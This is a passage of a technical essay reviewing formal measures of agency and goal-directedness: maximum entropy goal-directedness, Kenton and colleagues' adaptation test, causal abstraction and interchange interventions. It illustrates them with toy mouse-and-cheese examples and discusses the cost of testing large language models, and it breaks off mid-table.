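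MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is one of the models. Its maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of available actions, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best or only worst policy. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 6.9 for ten such choices. A system with a high score in a long task is therefore not necessarily more goal-directed than one with a lower score in a short task.

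MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each trial in which the perfect mouse gets the cheese is twice as probable under the best model as under random guessing, so ten such trials are 1,024 times as probable. For the 80 per cent mouse, ten trials with eight successes are only about seven times as probable.

When the policy is unknown, one can estimate MEG by replacing the average over the policy's runs with an average over recorded runs. This estimate is biased upward, because the same record is used to pick the best model and to score it. MacDermott and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but that is true only of the prediction score of any one model. Suppose a mouse moves at random, so that its true MEG is 0, and happens to get the cheese in seven trials out of ten. The estimate is then 0.08. It would also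 be 0.08 if the mouse got the cheese three times, and it would be 0 only with exactly five successes. The error shrinks as the record grows.

### Goals the system can't affect

If the mouse gets cheese wherever it goes, all its policies have the same expected utility. The only model is then the most random policy, which is the uniform one, so every policy scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any utility that the system's decisions don't influence.

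Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise MEG with a series of odd cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that wandering at random in a grid without cheese is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so the definition is too permissive. They accept that every policy has a MEG of 0 there, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but harmless if MEG measures evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way.

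They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. The mouse's moves do affect its path, so a modeller might draw arrows from its decisions to its utility, and then the theorem about goals the mouse can't affect wouldn't apply. The definition still gives 0, because all policies have the same expected utility.

Their remaining case, a stone that craves cheese, is more troublesome. If the model gives the stone only one option, the highest possible score is ln 1 = 0. But suppose the modeller lets it move towards the cheese, move away or stay put. The stone always stays put and never gets cheese, so the best model is the most random policy that never gets cheese, which moves away half the time and stays the other half. This model predicts staying with probability 1/2, against 1/3 for a uniform guess, so the stone scores ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With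 the minus sign it would score −0.41, as if it were avoiding cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The stone supports them to the extent that its score depends on which actions the modeller allows.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For instance, a content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences, but the observer may not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose a class of utility functions and define MEG as the highest score for any function in the class. The observer can also name some target variables, and the class then contains every utility function of those variables.

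If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions, because shifting and rescaling make no difference. One is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one is higher when it doesn't, and one is constant. The first two always give the same score, and the constant one always gives 0.

The target can include things that the system doesn't influence, such as its instructions. Suppose a robot hears "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obeys. If the target is only where the robot ends up, no utility function predicts its moves better than chance, and the robot scores 0. If the target also includes the instruction, a utility function that rewards a match predicts every move, and the robot scores 0.69.

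Any measure of this kind has to rule out the peculiar utility functions that can be made to fit any behaviour. MEG does this by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables, so the score depends heavily on which variables the modeller picks. Another solution is to penalise complicated utility functions, which is partly why Xu and Rivera chose sparse rewards as their version of simplicity.

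### Means that look like ends

A system that wants something usually has a reason to control whatever leads to it. The pseudo-terminal goals theorem identifies a case in which the means look at least as much like a goal as the end does. Let *D* be the decisions, *T* the target and *S* some variables between them. If the decisions carry no further information about *T* once *S* is known, then

MEG_*T*(*D*) ≤ MEG_*S*(*D*)

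The mouse on the ice, which chooses a direction without seeing the cheese, meets this condition. Once its final square is known, its choice of direction gives no further information about whether it gets the cheese. A utility function that assigns each square its probability of holding the cheese, 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left, therefore has the same expected value under every policy as the utility of getting the cheese. The maximum entropy policies are the same for both, so both predict the mouse's choice equally well. Some other utility function over squares might predict it better.

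The general proof works in the same way. For any utility function *U_T* over the target, it constructs one over the variables in between:

*U_S*(*s*) = Σ_*t* P(*t* | *s*) *U_T*(*t*)

The condition ensures that P(*t* | *s*) doesn't depend on the policy, so the two functions always have the same expected value. If a coin toss placed the cheese, a mouse that always headed right would score 0.69 for its position and 0 for the cheese.

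The condition fails for the mouse in the corridor. The mouse sees the cheese before it moves, and the cheese's position affects both its move and whether it eats. A perfect mouse goes left as often as right, so it scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for its own position. The mouse wants its position to depend on where the cheese is, so its position looks like a means of getting the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer needn't look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness. A system that is goal-directed towards next week's events must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's, provided that its decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's variables. The disadvantage is that MEG can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to be on the right, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal edges can.

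### Computing the score

Most systems make many decisions, and early decisions affect what is possible later. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They prove that in these processes, each attainable expected utility has exactly one most random policy. Soft value iteration, a method by Brian Ziebart, finds this policy by working backwards from the last decision.

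At the last decision, the value *Q* of an action is its expected utility. At an earlier decision *t*, with *s′* as the state that follows,

*Q*_*t*(*s*, *d*) = E[ *U*_*t* + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β*Q*_{*t*+1}(*s′*, *d′*)) ]

and the model picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*_*t*(*s*, *d*)).

An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm. The logarithm equals the expected value of the model's own next choice plus 1/β times the entropy of that choice, so when β is positive, states with many good ways to continue get a higher value. Suppose β = 1 and a mouse has to enter one of two rooms, each with two doors. In room A there is cheese worth 1 behind both doors, and in room B behind only one. The best result is 1 in either room, but the logarithm is 1.69 for room A and 1.31 for room B. The model enters room A with probability 0.59 because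 more of its doors lead to cheese.

It remains to find the β that predicts the system best. The prediction score changes with β at the rate

E_π[*U*] − E_*m*[*U*]

which is the system's expected utility minus the model's. If the system does better than the model, β should rise, and if it does worse, β should fall. The algorithm repeats three steps until β settles: it runs soft value iteration, calculates this difference and moves β in proportion to it. The score has a single peak as a function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower one.

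For the 80 per cent mouse, the system's expected utility is 0.6, while the model's is 0 at β = 0. Adding the full difference between the two to β at each step gives β = 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.69. For a perfect mouse, β rises forever, but the score approaches its limit. The score is 0.57 at β = 1, 0.67 at β = 2 and 0.69 at β = 3.

The algorithm requires running different policies in the environment and measuring what happens, so a record of the system's behaviour isn't enough by itself. It doesn't require a causal diagram of the environment.

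If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function. A second algorithm then adjusts the network's weights together with β, raising the utility of outcomes that the system reaches more often than the model does and lowering the utility of those it reaches less often. This search can stop at a local optimum, so its result is a lower bound on MEG, which is the highest score of any function in the class.

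### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. It gets 10 points for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. For the unknown-utility score, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units that assigns a utility to each square.

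In one experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal to two, three and four squares along the top row and the last column. They computed the best policy for each version and then scored it:

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

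They report that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier. Their explanation is that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. This fits the first three rows, but the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 in the last row, and they don't discuss this.

The unknown-utility score stays high because even with a large goal region, the best policy consistently heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's path better than the true reward does. The policy therefore looks strongly goal-directed, though towards a narrower goal than the one it was computed for.

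The first row shows that these figures are lower bounds. A network of this size should be able to represent the true reward closely, since the reward depends only on the square. The highest score over all its utility functions should therefore be about 37.8 or more, but the search averaged only 34.3 over several runs. The paper doesn't state how many actions the traveller can choose from or how many moves it makes, so a reader can't work out how close any of these scores is to the maximum.

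The other experiment added noise. The traveller followed the best policy but took a random action with probability ε.

| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero when the policy is nearly random, as they should, since such a policy doesn't serve any goal. But the score for the true reward falls surprisingly early. When the goal is the original single square, making one action in ten random cuts it from 37.8 to 2.4. This is probably because maximum entropy models make mistakes rarer when they lose more reward. A model with a high β almost never steps off the cliff, but the noisy agent does so as readily as it makes any other mistake.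 Only a model with a low β gives that mistake enough probability, and it predicts the rest of the journey badly. The unknown-utility score falls less, to 26.1, perhaps because training can find a utility function under which those mistakes lose less utility.

The score for a known goal depends on how a system fails as well as how often. A system that mostly pursues its goal but sometimes malfunctions at random could score much lower than one that makes many small errors.

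### Scores under changed conditions

A MEG score holds only for the situations the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores. Suppose two mice would make the same move everywhere except at the entrance of a building. One enters a maze with ten forks and takes the correct turn at each, which gives it a score of about 6.9. The other enters an empty room where nothing it does matters and scores about 0, although it would have solved the maze just as well.

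Two goals can also predict the same behaviour equally well until conditions change. In one example of goal misgeneralisation, the coin in a video game was always at the end of the level. While the coin stays there, MEG can't show whether a network is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

These conditions also include other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG assumes a single agent, and that accounting for agents who influence one another makes the problem computationally intractable. Their example is two mice that smell the same cheese and try to predict each other's moves. One can still compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score no longer applies if the other mouse changes its policy in response.

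MacDermott and colleagues call this dependence on observed conditions the main drawback of MEG compared with the approach of Kenton and colleagues. They suggest that computing MEG on interventional distributions (behaviour recorded after an experimenter changes the environment) may fix it, but they leave this to future work and don't specify how to combine results from different conditions.

The mouse on the ice shows that the method of combining them matters. Suppose a mouse always heads right. This is the only best policy on the original ice and the only worst policy on the polished ice, and the mouse scores 0.69 on each. Two separate scores would therefore not show its failure to adapt unless they had signs. With a single β for both conditions, a model that predicts "right" with probability *p* on the original ice must predict it with probability 1 − *p* on the polished ice. Across the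 two conditions, no such model predicts this mouse better than a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0. A mouse that learns to head left on the polished ice scores 0.69, and one that chooses the better direction only 60 per cent of the time on each kind of ice scores 0.02. Computed with a single β, MEG is a graded version of the adaptation test, like the measure by Orseau and colleagues.

It would also help with the rock that blocks a pipe. If only one of ten possible sizes fits, the rock has the highest possible score, ln 10 = 2.30. If half the data come from a wider pipe that needs a different size, the score drops to 0.51. It stays above 0 because being the right size half the time is still better than chance with ten sizes. Pipes of more widths would lower it further.

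Nobody seems to have published such an extension of MEG since. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) varies the environment, but it compares agents with an optimal policy instead of computing MEG. It also cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design the environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. That result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to each new environment. A frozen network that keeps heading right on polished ice violates the last assumption, so an observer who relied on the result could be wrong about its goal.

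## Choosing the variables and the level of description

Both the adaptation test and MEG start from a list of variables that somebody has chosen, and a different list can give a different result for the same system.

### One thermometer, three modellers

Kenton and colleagues show this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer (*B*). A workshop builds the thermometer (*T*), and its reading is correct or not (*C*), so the graph is *B* → *T* → *C*. To make the example concrete, suppose the blueprint asks for either a Celsius or a Fahrenheit scale, and a reading counts as correct if the thermometer has the scale the town uses. At first the town uses Celsius and the workshop follows the blueprint.

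One modeller records all three variables. The designer draws the other scale if the workshop starts reading its blueprints the wrong way round or if the town switches to Fahrenheit, so both *T̃* and *C̃* have edges into *B̃*. Only the edge from *C̃* is terminal, because the designer would stop caring how the workshop reads blueprints if every thermometer counted as correct.

A second modeller records only *T* and *C*. *T̃* is now how often the workshop makes each kind of thermometer. When the town switches to Fahrenheit, the workshop's output does too, so there is a terminal edge from *C̃* to *T̃*. When the workshop misreads its blueprints, the designer compensates, so this modeller sees no change.

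A third modeller records only *B* and *T*. The blueprint changes when the workshop's reading of it changes, and *T* has no children in this model, so the edge from *T̃* to *B̃* is terminal.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*, *T* and *C* | decision | chance | utility |
| *T* and *C* | not in the model | decision | utility |
| *B* and *T* | decision | utility | not in the model |

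Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable. Somebody decided what kind of thermometer to make, and the designer wants the blueprint to produce a particular kind. The results are also consistent, because *T̃* stands for the workshop's way of reading blueprints in two of the models and for its output in the other. In general, if a model leaves out a utility but includes the variables that directly cause it, the algorithms label those variables utilities. If it leaves out a decision, they label the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and hold that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a frame.

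But the three frames do not predict equally well. The third modeller would expect the designer to go on wanting Celsius thermometers after the town had switched. Each frame is accurate only while whatever it omits stays the same. So the variable labelled "utility" is the last one recorded on the way to what an agent wants, and the agent may ultimately want something else. This matters to anyone using the test to find out what an AI system is ultimately pursuing.

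### What makes a good variable

The algorithms take the variables as given, and Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing them. A variable should stand for something that matters, either because an agent could use it to influence the world or because it is valuable in itself. It should be clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. The variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another. For example, a model of the mouse shouldn't have one variable for "the mouse is in the left square" and another for "the mouse is in the right square", because nobody can make both true at once.

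This advice helps only when the modeller can already tell what the things in the world are. Suppose trained players walk around a world like that of Minecraft, a video game built out of blocks, and the only variables are the colours of each location at each moment. No location is an agent, since the players move from one to another, but the algorithms might still report agents.

The mouse's corridor shows why. Suppose somebody records only whether the right-hand square is brown, which it is when the mouse is there, and whether any cheese gets eaten. The square is brown on 75 per cent of trials while the cheese is usually on the right, and on 25 per cent after the cheese moves to the left and the mouse has learned this. If the experimenter feeds the mouse wherever it goes, the colour stops responding to the cheese. The edge is therefore terminal, and the algorithms classify the colour of the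 floor as a decision. The same experiment on the left-hand square gives the same result, and in a larger world the algorithms could classify every place a player might go in the same way.

To find the player instead of the floor, the modeller needs a variable such as "where this player is". That variable depends on the colours of many locations, and no fixed set of locations corresponds to the player. The modeller also has to work out how to set the variable, for example which blocks to change so that a player moves three steps north without turning into something else.

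### Which variables count as mechanisms

Even a good list of variables has to be sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that two diagrams of the same mouse get different verdicts depending on this sorting, and they avoid the problem by defining MEG on ordinary causal models. A mouse that always walks to the cheese it sees scores 0.69 whether or not the diagram includes mechanisms. They also treat the utility as a hypothesis about the mouse instead of looking for it among the system's own variables. The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues label the cheese variable itself a utility, while MacDermott and colleagues add a separate utility that depends on it.

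Carey raised the same difficulty for physical systems in the comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues, and thought the clear definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them in practice. Everitt replied that in the repeated game, the object-level variables are enough to produce the mechanisms.

This works for the mouse, whose policy is the pattern in *D* across many trials. It also answers MacDermott and colleagues, because their two drawings describe the same repeated game and would end up with the same mechanisms.

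But the reply starts from the object-level variables and assumes that the situation repeats. Running the coloured world a thousand times would produce a mechanism for every location, and the floor would still be classified as a decision. A one-time merger has no pattern across trials unless the modeller groups it with other mergers, which requires deciding what counts as the same situation.

### What MEG finds and misses

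MEG requires a choice of decisions and targets instead of a division into mechanisms and object-level variables, and the score depends just as heavily on that choice. Suppose a clockwork mouse makes the same ten left or right turns on every run, whatever is in the maze. A utility function that gives 1 to this sequence of turns and 0 to all others predicts each turn perfectly. The mouse therefore gets the maximum score of 6.9 when its own turns are the target.

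MacDermott and colleagues note that this happens to every deterministic policy if the class of utility functions is rich enough. If the system's actions depend on what it sees, the target must also include what it sees. They therefore think that computing a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

The opposite mistake is to leave out the real goal. Suppose a mouse always walks to a heat lamp, and the lamp's side is independent of the cheese's side. If the experimenter records only the cheese, the mouse scores 0. If the experimenter also records the lamp's position and whether the mouse ends up warm, the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score means the chosen variables lack evidence of goal-directedness, not that the mouse lacks a goal.

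How finely the modeller divides the outcomes also matters. Suppose a room has eight exits, four of which lead to cheese, and a mouse always takes the same one of the four. The best model of a mouse that wants cheese chooses at random among the four, so it predicts the actual exit with probability 1/4, compared with 1/8 for a uniform guess. The score is ln 2, or 0.69. If the target is instead the exit the mouse uses, a utility function can single out that exit, and the score triples to ln 8, or 2.08. Neither score shows whether the mouse prefers that exit or takes it out of habit.

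### When a simple model is true of a detailed one

"Where this player is" and "the mouse's policy" both summarise many smaller events. There are several precise criteria for when such a summary can serve as a variable in a causal model.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) begin *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* with the example of total blood cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found that raising it reduced the risk. According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL cholesterol raises the risk and HDL cholesterol lowers it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL therefore change the total by the same amount but have opposite effects. Because raising total cholesterol by 20 units has no single effect, the total can't be a cause in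 a model of heart disease.

Their definition of a good summary uses two functions. The function τ computes the high-level variables from the low-level ones, as adding LDL and HDL does. The function ω matches each permitted low-level intervention *i* with a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every permitted *i*,

τ( P_low( · | do(*i*) ) ) = P_high( · | do(ω(*i*)) )

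On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the detailed system and then summarises what happened. On the right, the experimenter summarises the intervention and predicts the outcome with the simple model. The two results must agree. Every high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one low-level intervention. And if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its high-level counterpart must extend the other's or be identical to it.

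For example, suppose two mice run in separate icy corridors with the same chance of slipping and the same chance that the cheese is on the right. The first mouse seeks cheese and the second avoids it. Let *N* be the number of mice that head right and *K* the number that get cheese. On the original ice, a mouse heading right gets cheese with probability 0.70 and a mouse heading left with probability 0.30. If one mouse heads right and the other left, *K* is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, whichever mouse headed right. The model *N* → *K* is therefore an exact transformation of the model with both mice, as long as every permitted intervention sets both directions together or both outcomes together.

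In the comments, Kenton expected that coarse-graining (replacing detailed variables with fewer, broader ones) can change the number of agents, as with the actor and critic, but not whether there are any. In this example, however, both agents disappear. When the experimenter polishes the ice in both corridors, the seeker switches to the left and the avoider to the right, so *N* is 1 before and after. Moving the cheese in both corridors has the same result. If the mice also break ties in opposite directions, the rule for *N* never responds to anything that changes both corridors alike, and the algorithms find no agent. Kenton and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, where they warn that the coarseness of the variables may affect whether the algorithms discover agents.

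### Stricter definitions

The match between *N* and *K* relies on probabilities that happen to be equal. Suppose that on one trial the cheese is on the right in the first corridor and on the left in the second, and neither mouse slips. If the first mouse goes right and the second left, both get cheese. If they swap directions, neither does, although *N* is 1 in both cases.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object to exact transformations for this kind of reason. With the right probabilities, an exact transformation can link two models that most people would consider significantly different. They also object that the separate function ω can hide differences between the interventions available at the two levels. They propose a series of stricter definitions:

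- A uniform transformation has to hold for every probability distribution over the chance factors, not just a convenient one.
- In a τ-abstraction, τ also determines which interventions correspond. Setting both mice to the right matches setting *N* to 2. Setting only the first mouse to the right leaves *N* at either 1 or 2, so it doesn't match any high-level intervention.
- A strong abstraction has to cover every possible high-level intervention.
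- A constructive abstraction is a strong one in which τ sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, each of which determines one high-level variable. Some low-level variables may be left over.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice. It lets us identify the part of the system that a high-level variable describes. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive, in which the groups of low-level variables need not correspond to the high-level ones.

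These definitions exclude the two mice in independent corridors. But suppose the same chance events govern both corridors, so the cheese is always on the same side in both and the mice slip on the same trials. If one mouse heads right and the other left, exactly one of them gets cheese on every trial. *N* → *K* then passes even the test for a constructive abstraction, but it contains no agent. So a description can be faithful by the strictest of these standards and leave out agents that a more detailed description would show. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system, so a modeller who wants to know about agents has to choose the variables with that aim in mind.

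### Beliefs and goals in a network

Beckers and Halpern open by asking whether a model of a person in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model in terms of neurons. For an artificial neural network, experiments can test whether a higher-level model is a faithful abstraction, because an experimenter can read and change every activation, the numbers the network computes between input and output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) adapted the definitions of strong and constructive abstraction for this purpose. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a network has learned, and as a protection against plausible explanations that are unrelated to the network's internal workings.

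The standard experiment is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input and replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, then makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree. The share of swaps in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, suppose a trained network takes as input which side the cheese is on and whether the ice is dull or polished, and always heads in the better direction. One hypothesis is that some of its activations hold a belief about where the cheese is, which later layers combine with the state of the ice. Another is that those activations hold only the direction to take.

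The experimenter runs the network with the cheese on the right and polished ice, and it heads left. In a second run, with the cheese on the left and dull ice, it also heads left. The experimenter then repeats the first run with the activations from the second. If those activations encode a belief about where the cheese is, the network should now head right, as it would on polished ice with the cheese on the left. If they encode a direction to head in, it should still head left. Without the swap, both hypotheses predict the same behavior.

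"Belief" is a valid high-level variable of the network if some function of the network's activations gives its value, an experimenter can set it, and setting it always has the effect that the high-level model predicts. Like total cholesterol, it would fail the last condition if setting it to the same value in different ways had different effects, for example if two ways of producing the belief "the cheese is on the left" led to different behaviour in the same situation.

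A "goal" has to meet the same standard, in combination with beliefs. Changing the goal from seeking cheese to avoiding it should reverse the network's direction for both cheese positions and on both kinds of ice, without changing its beliefs. A strong abstraction has to hold for every combination of goal and belief, including combinations that never came up in training.

Interchange interventions are poorly suited to testing whether a variable inside a network represents its goal. They copy a value from one run to another, so the value has to differ between runs. If a network has only ever sought cheese, its goal, if it has one, is the same in every run, and copying it changes nothing. An experimenter could use a network that receives its goal as an instruction, but then the swap might show only where the network stores the instruction.

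A "policy" is a mechanism that describes what the network would do across many inputs, so no activation in a single run is the policy. To apply the adaptation definition, the high-level model would also have to include the rules of the environment, and the policy would have to respond to them as the mechanised graph specifies. The abstraction would therefore have to cover both the network and whatever can change its behaviour, such as its training or the record of events it has read. Finding a belief or a goal in the activations of one run would not show that the policy responds this way.

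Few real networks would match a simple algorithm on every swap. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested requiring only approximate agreement, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be better than an accurate but complicated one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops this idea for τ-abstractions. An experimenter who accepts approximate agreement also has to decide how much disagreement to allow.

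### Maps that find any algorithm

A network usually encodes a belief across many neurons, each of which also has other roles. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations and look for the variable in one part of the result. They swap values in that part, then apply the inverse to return to ordinary activations. Most work uses a linear map, such as a rotation, based on the hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces.

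The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and some evidence suggests that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. For example, different inputs must lead to different activations and, roughly, a layer's activations must be able to lead to any of the possible outputs.

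The first condition suggests why the result holds. If the activations still distinguish every input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's variables from them by itself. The experimenter then finds a belief about the cheese in the network because the map computed one.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this by repeating earlier experiments with more complex maps, on a task that involves judging whether pairs of items are equal. The algorithms no longer matched the first layer more easily than the others, and non-linear maps reached an accuracy of over 80 per cent on networks with random weights. The researchers then used language models from the Pythia suite and a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, such as "Ann" after "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to". Their maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models, which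 had learned nothing. They also found matches for the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. An experimenter who allows only linear maps may miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly, while one who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they look for. The researchers see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

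The finding here depends on restricting the maps to linear ones, just as a MEG result depends on leaving a system's own actions out of the target. The experimenter sets both limits beforehand.

A match can still be informative despite the theorem. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models were trained, so training did change something the method can detect. If a simple map achieves a match on a trained network but not on an untrained copy, that is some evidence about what the network learned. Without that comparison, even a perfect match is hardly evidence. A restricted map may still not single out one algorithm, since work by Méloux and colleagues, which Sutter and colleagues cite, shows that many algorithms can match the same network.

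### Claims to have found an agent inside a network

A researcher might report that a network contains an agent, with a belief about where the cheese is, a goal of getting it and a step that combines the two. If the researcher put no restrictions on the alignment map, the same method could also have matched the network to a lookup table with the same outputs, or matched a randomly initialised network to the researcher's model of an agent. To judge the report, readers would need to know which maps the researcher allowed, whether those maps failed on an untrained network, and whether they also matched the trained network to an algorithm without goals.

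The choice of swaps matters as much as the choice of map. A claim about a goal needs swaps that change the goal but not the belief, because a high overall accuracy could come entirely from swaps of beliefs. The choice of high-level variables also affects what kind of agent the researcher can find. As with the thermometer, if the model includes only the direction the network chooses, the researcher may find an agent whose goal is to go right. Adding the cheese to the model may instead lead the researcher to an agent whose goal is to eat.

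Claims about the network's behaviour don't depend on an alignment map, because an experimenter can observe where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese without decoding any activations. A network could therefore pass the adaptation test on those variables, either by changing its behaviour within a run or through retraining, even if no simple map links its activations to a belief or a goal.

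## The cost and difficulty of running these tests on large networks

Testing a network's behaviour avoids having to decode its activations, but it still requires running experiments. In the comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues, a reader asked how much computation the method needs. Kenton replied that he hadn't considered this in detail, but thought the running time would grow as *N*² for *N* variables.

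### Counting the experiments

*N*² is roughly the number of pairs of variables. The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs, and ten object-level variables with their ten mechanisms make 380. But the leave-one-out procedure rules out an edge only after trying every combination of values of the other variables. If the experimenter uses only deterministic rules, the mouse's policy has 2 possible values and the ice and cheese rules have 4 each. Finding every edge into any one of *D*, *X*, *U* and *D̃* then takes 128 combinations of the other five variables, and finding every edge into either *X̃* or *Ũ* takes 64. Testing all 30 pairs therefore requires 640 settings.

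The number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of pairs. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no causes can follow 2^(2^*k*) deterministic rules, which is 4 for one cause and about 4.3 billion for five. Even two causes per variable can make a full search impractical. In a model with a decision, one variable with a single cause and eight variables with two causes each, the nine mechanisms that could influence the policy have 4 × 16^8 combined settings, or about 17 billion.

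An experimenter can skip many of these settings. The search for an edge stops at the first difference, so finding an edge that exists often takes few tests, while showing that one doesn't exist takes the full search. A modeller who is sure that events in a single run can't change the policy doesn't need to set *D*, *X* and *U* when looking for edges into *D̃*, which leaves the 16 combinations of ice and cheese rules. These also cover both tests for a terminal edge, because two of the four rules for each variable ignore its cause.

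The proof of the correctness theorem uses an experiment that reverses the utility's rule and needs only two settings. But the experimenter has to already know the path from the decision to the utility and assume that the system would optimise along it.

Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery algorithms exist but usually need stronger assumptions. Ordinary methods for graphs without loops could find the object-level edges, but the mechanisms need methods that allow loops. Many fast methods also assume that a cause's effects along different routes never cancel out exactly, which is false for the mouse. On the original ice, it heads right and ends up on the right 75 per cent of the time. On the polished ice, it heads left but slips 75 per cent of the time, so it ends up on the right just as often. A method that polished the ice and let the mouse adapt would find no effect on its position.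 Such cancellation is likely whenever a system reaches the same outcome in a new way. The leave-one-out procedure avoids this mistake by holding the policy fixed, which is part of why it is slow.

The size of a network doesn't affect these counts if the experimenter records only its behaviour. A language model that picks one of two doors contributes a single binary variable, however many weights it has, though each experiment takes more compute with a larger model. The counts grow very large if the experimenter looks for agents among a network's activations. A layer of 4,096 activations, with a mechanism variable for each, has 8,192 variables and about 67 million ordered pairs.

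### Deciding what counts as a response

The algorithms draw an edge whenever two probability distributions differ at all. Estimates from a finite number of games nearly always differ a little, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold for drawing an edge.

Suppose the experimenter tests each of the mouse's 23 missing edges in ten settings and counts a difference as real if noise would produce one that large only 5 per cent of the time. Noise alone would then produce 11 or 12 apparent responses, on average, among the 230 comparisons. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, but the stricter threshold requires more runs. The table gives the number of runs per setting needed to detect a real change four times out of five.

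| Change in the chance of heading right | Runs for one comparison | Runs with the correction for 230 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| from 60 to 40 per cent | about 95 | about 250 |
| from 51 to 50 per cent | about 39,000 | about 103,000 |

A lax threshold can also hide an agent, because an edge loses its terminal mark if the policy ever seems to respond while the decision has no effects. If the experimenter makes 20 such comparisons at the 5 per cent threshold, noise will remove a genuine mark 64 per cent of the time. Correcting for the number of comparisons reduces this error but might make the experimenter miss a real response, such as when a mouse that is about to be carried still heads for the cheese's usual side.

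For a one-word choice, an experimenter with access to a language model can read the exact probability of each answer, so there is no sampling noise. But almost any change to the prompt shifts these probabilities slightly, even a rewording that keeps the meaning, so the algorithm would find a response to almost every change. The threshold therefore has to be a minimum effect size. One reasonable choice is to count only responses that are clearly larger than those caused by harmless rewordings. The definition doesn't include a threshold, so two experimenters who chose different ones could disagree about whether the same model is an agent.

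### Four ways to change a mechanism for a language model

A mechanism intervention has to change a rule in a way that the policy can respond to. There are at least four ways to do this for a trained language model, and they test different systems.

| What the experimenter does | What has the chance to adapt | Cost of each setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model again from the start in the changed environment | The whole training process | A full training run |
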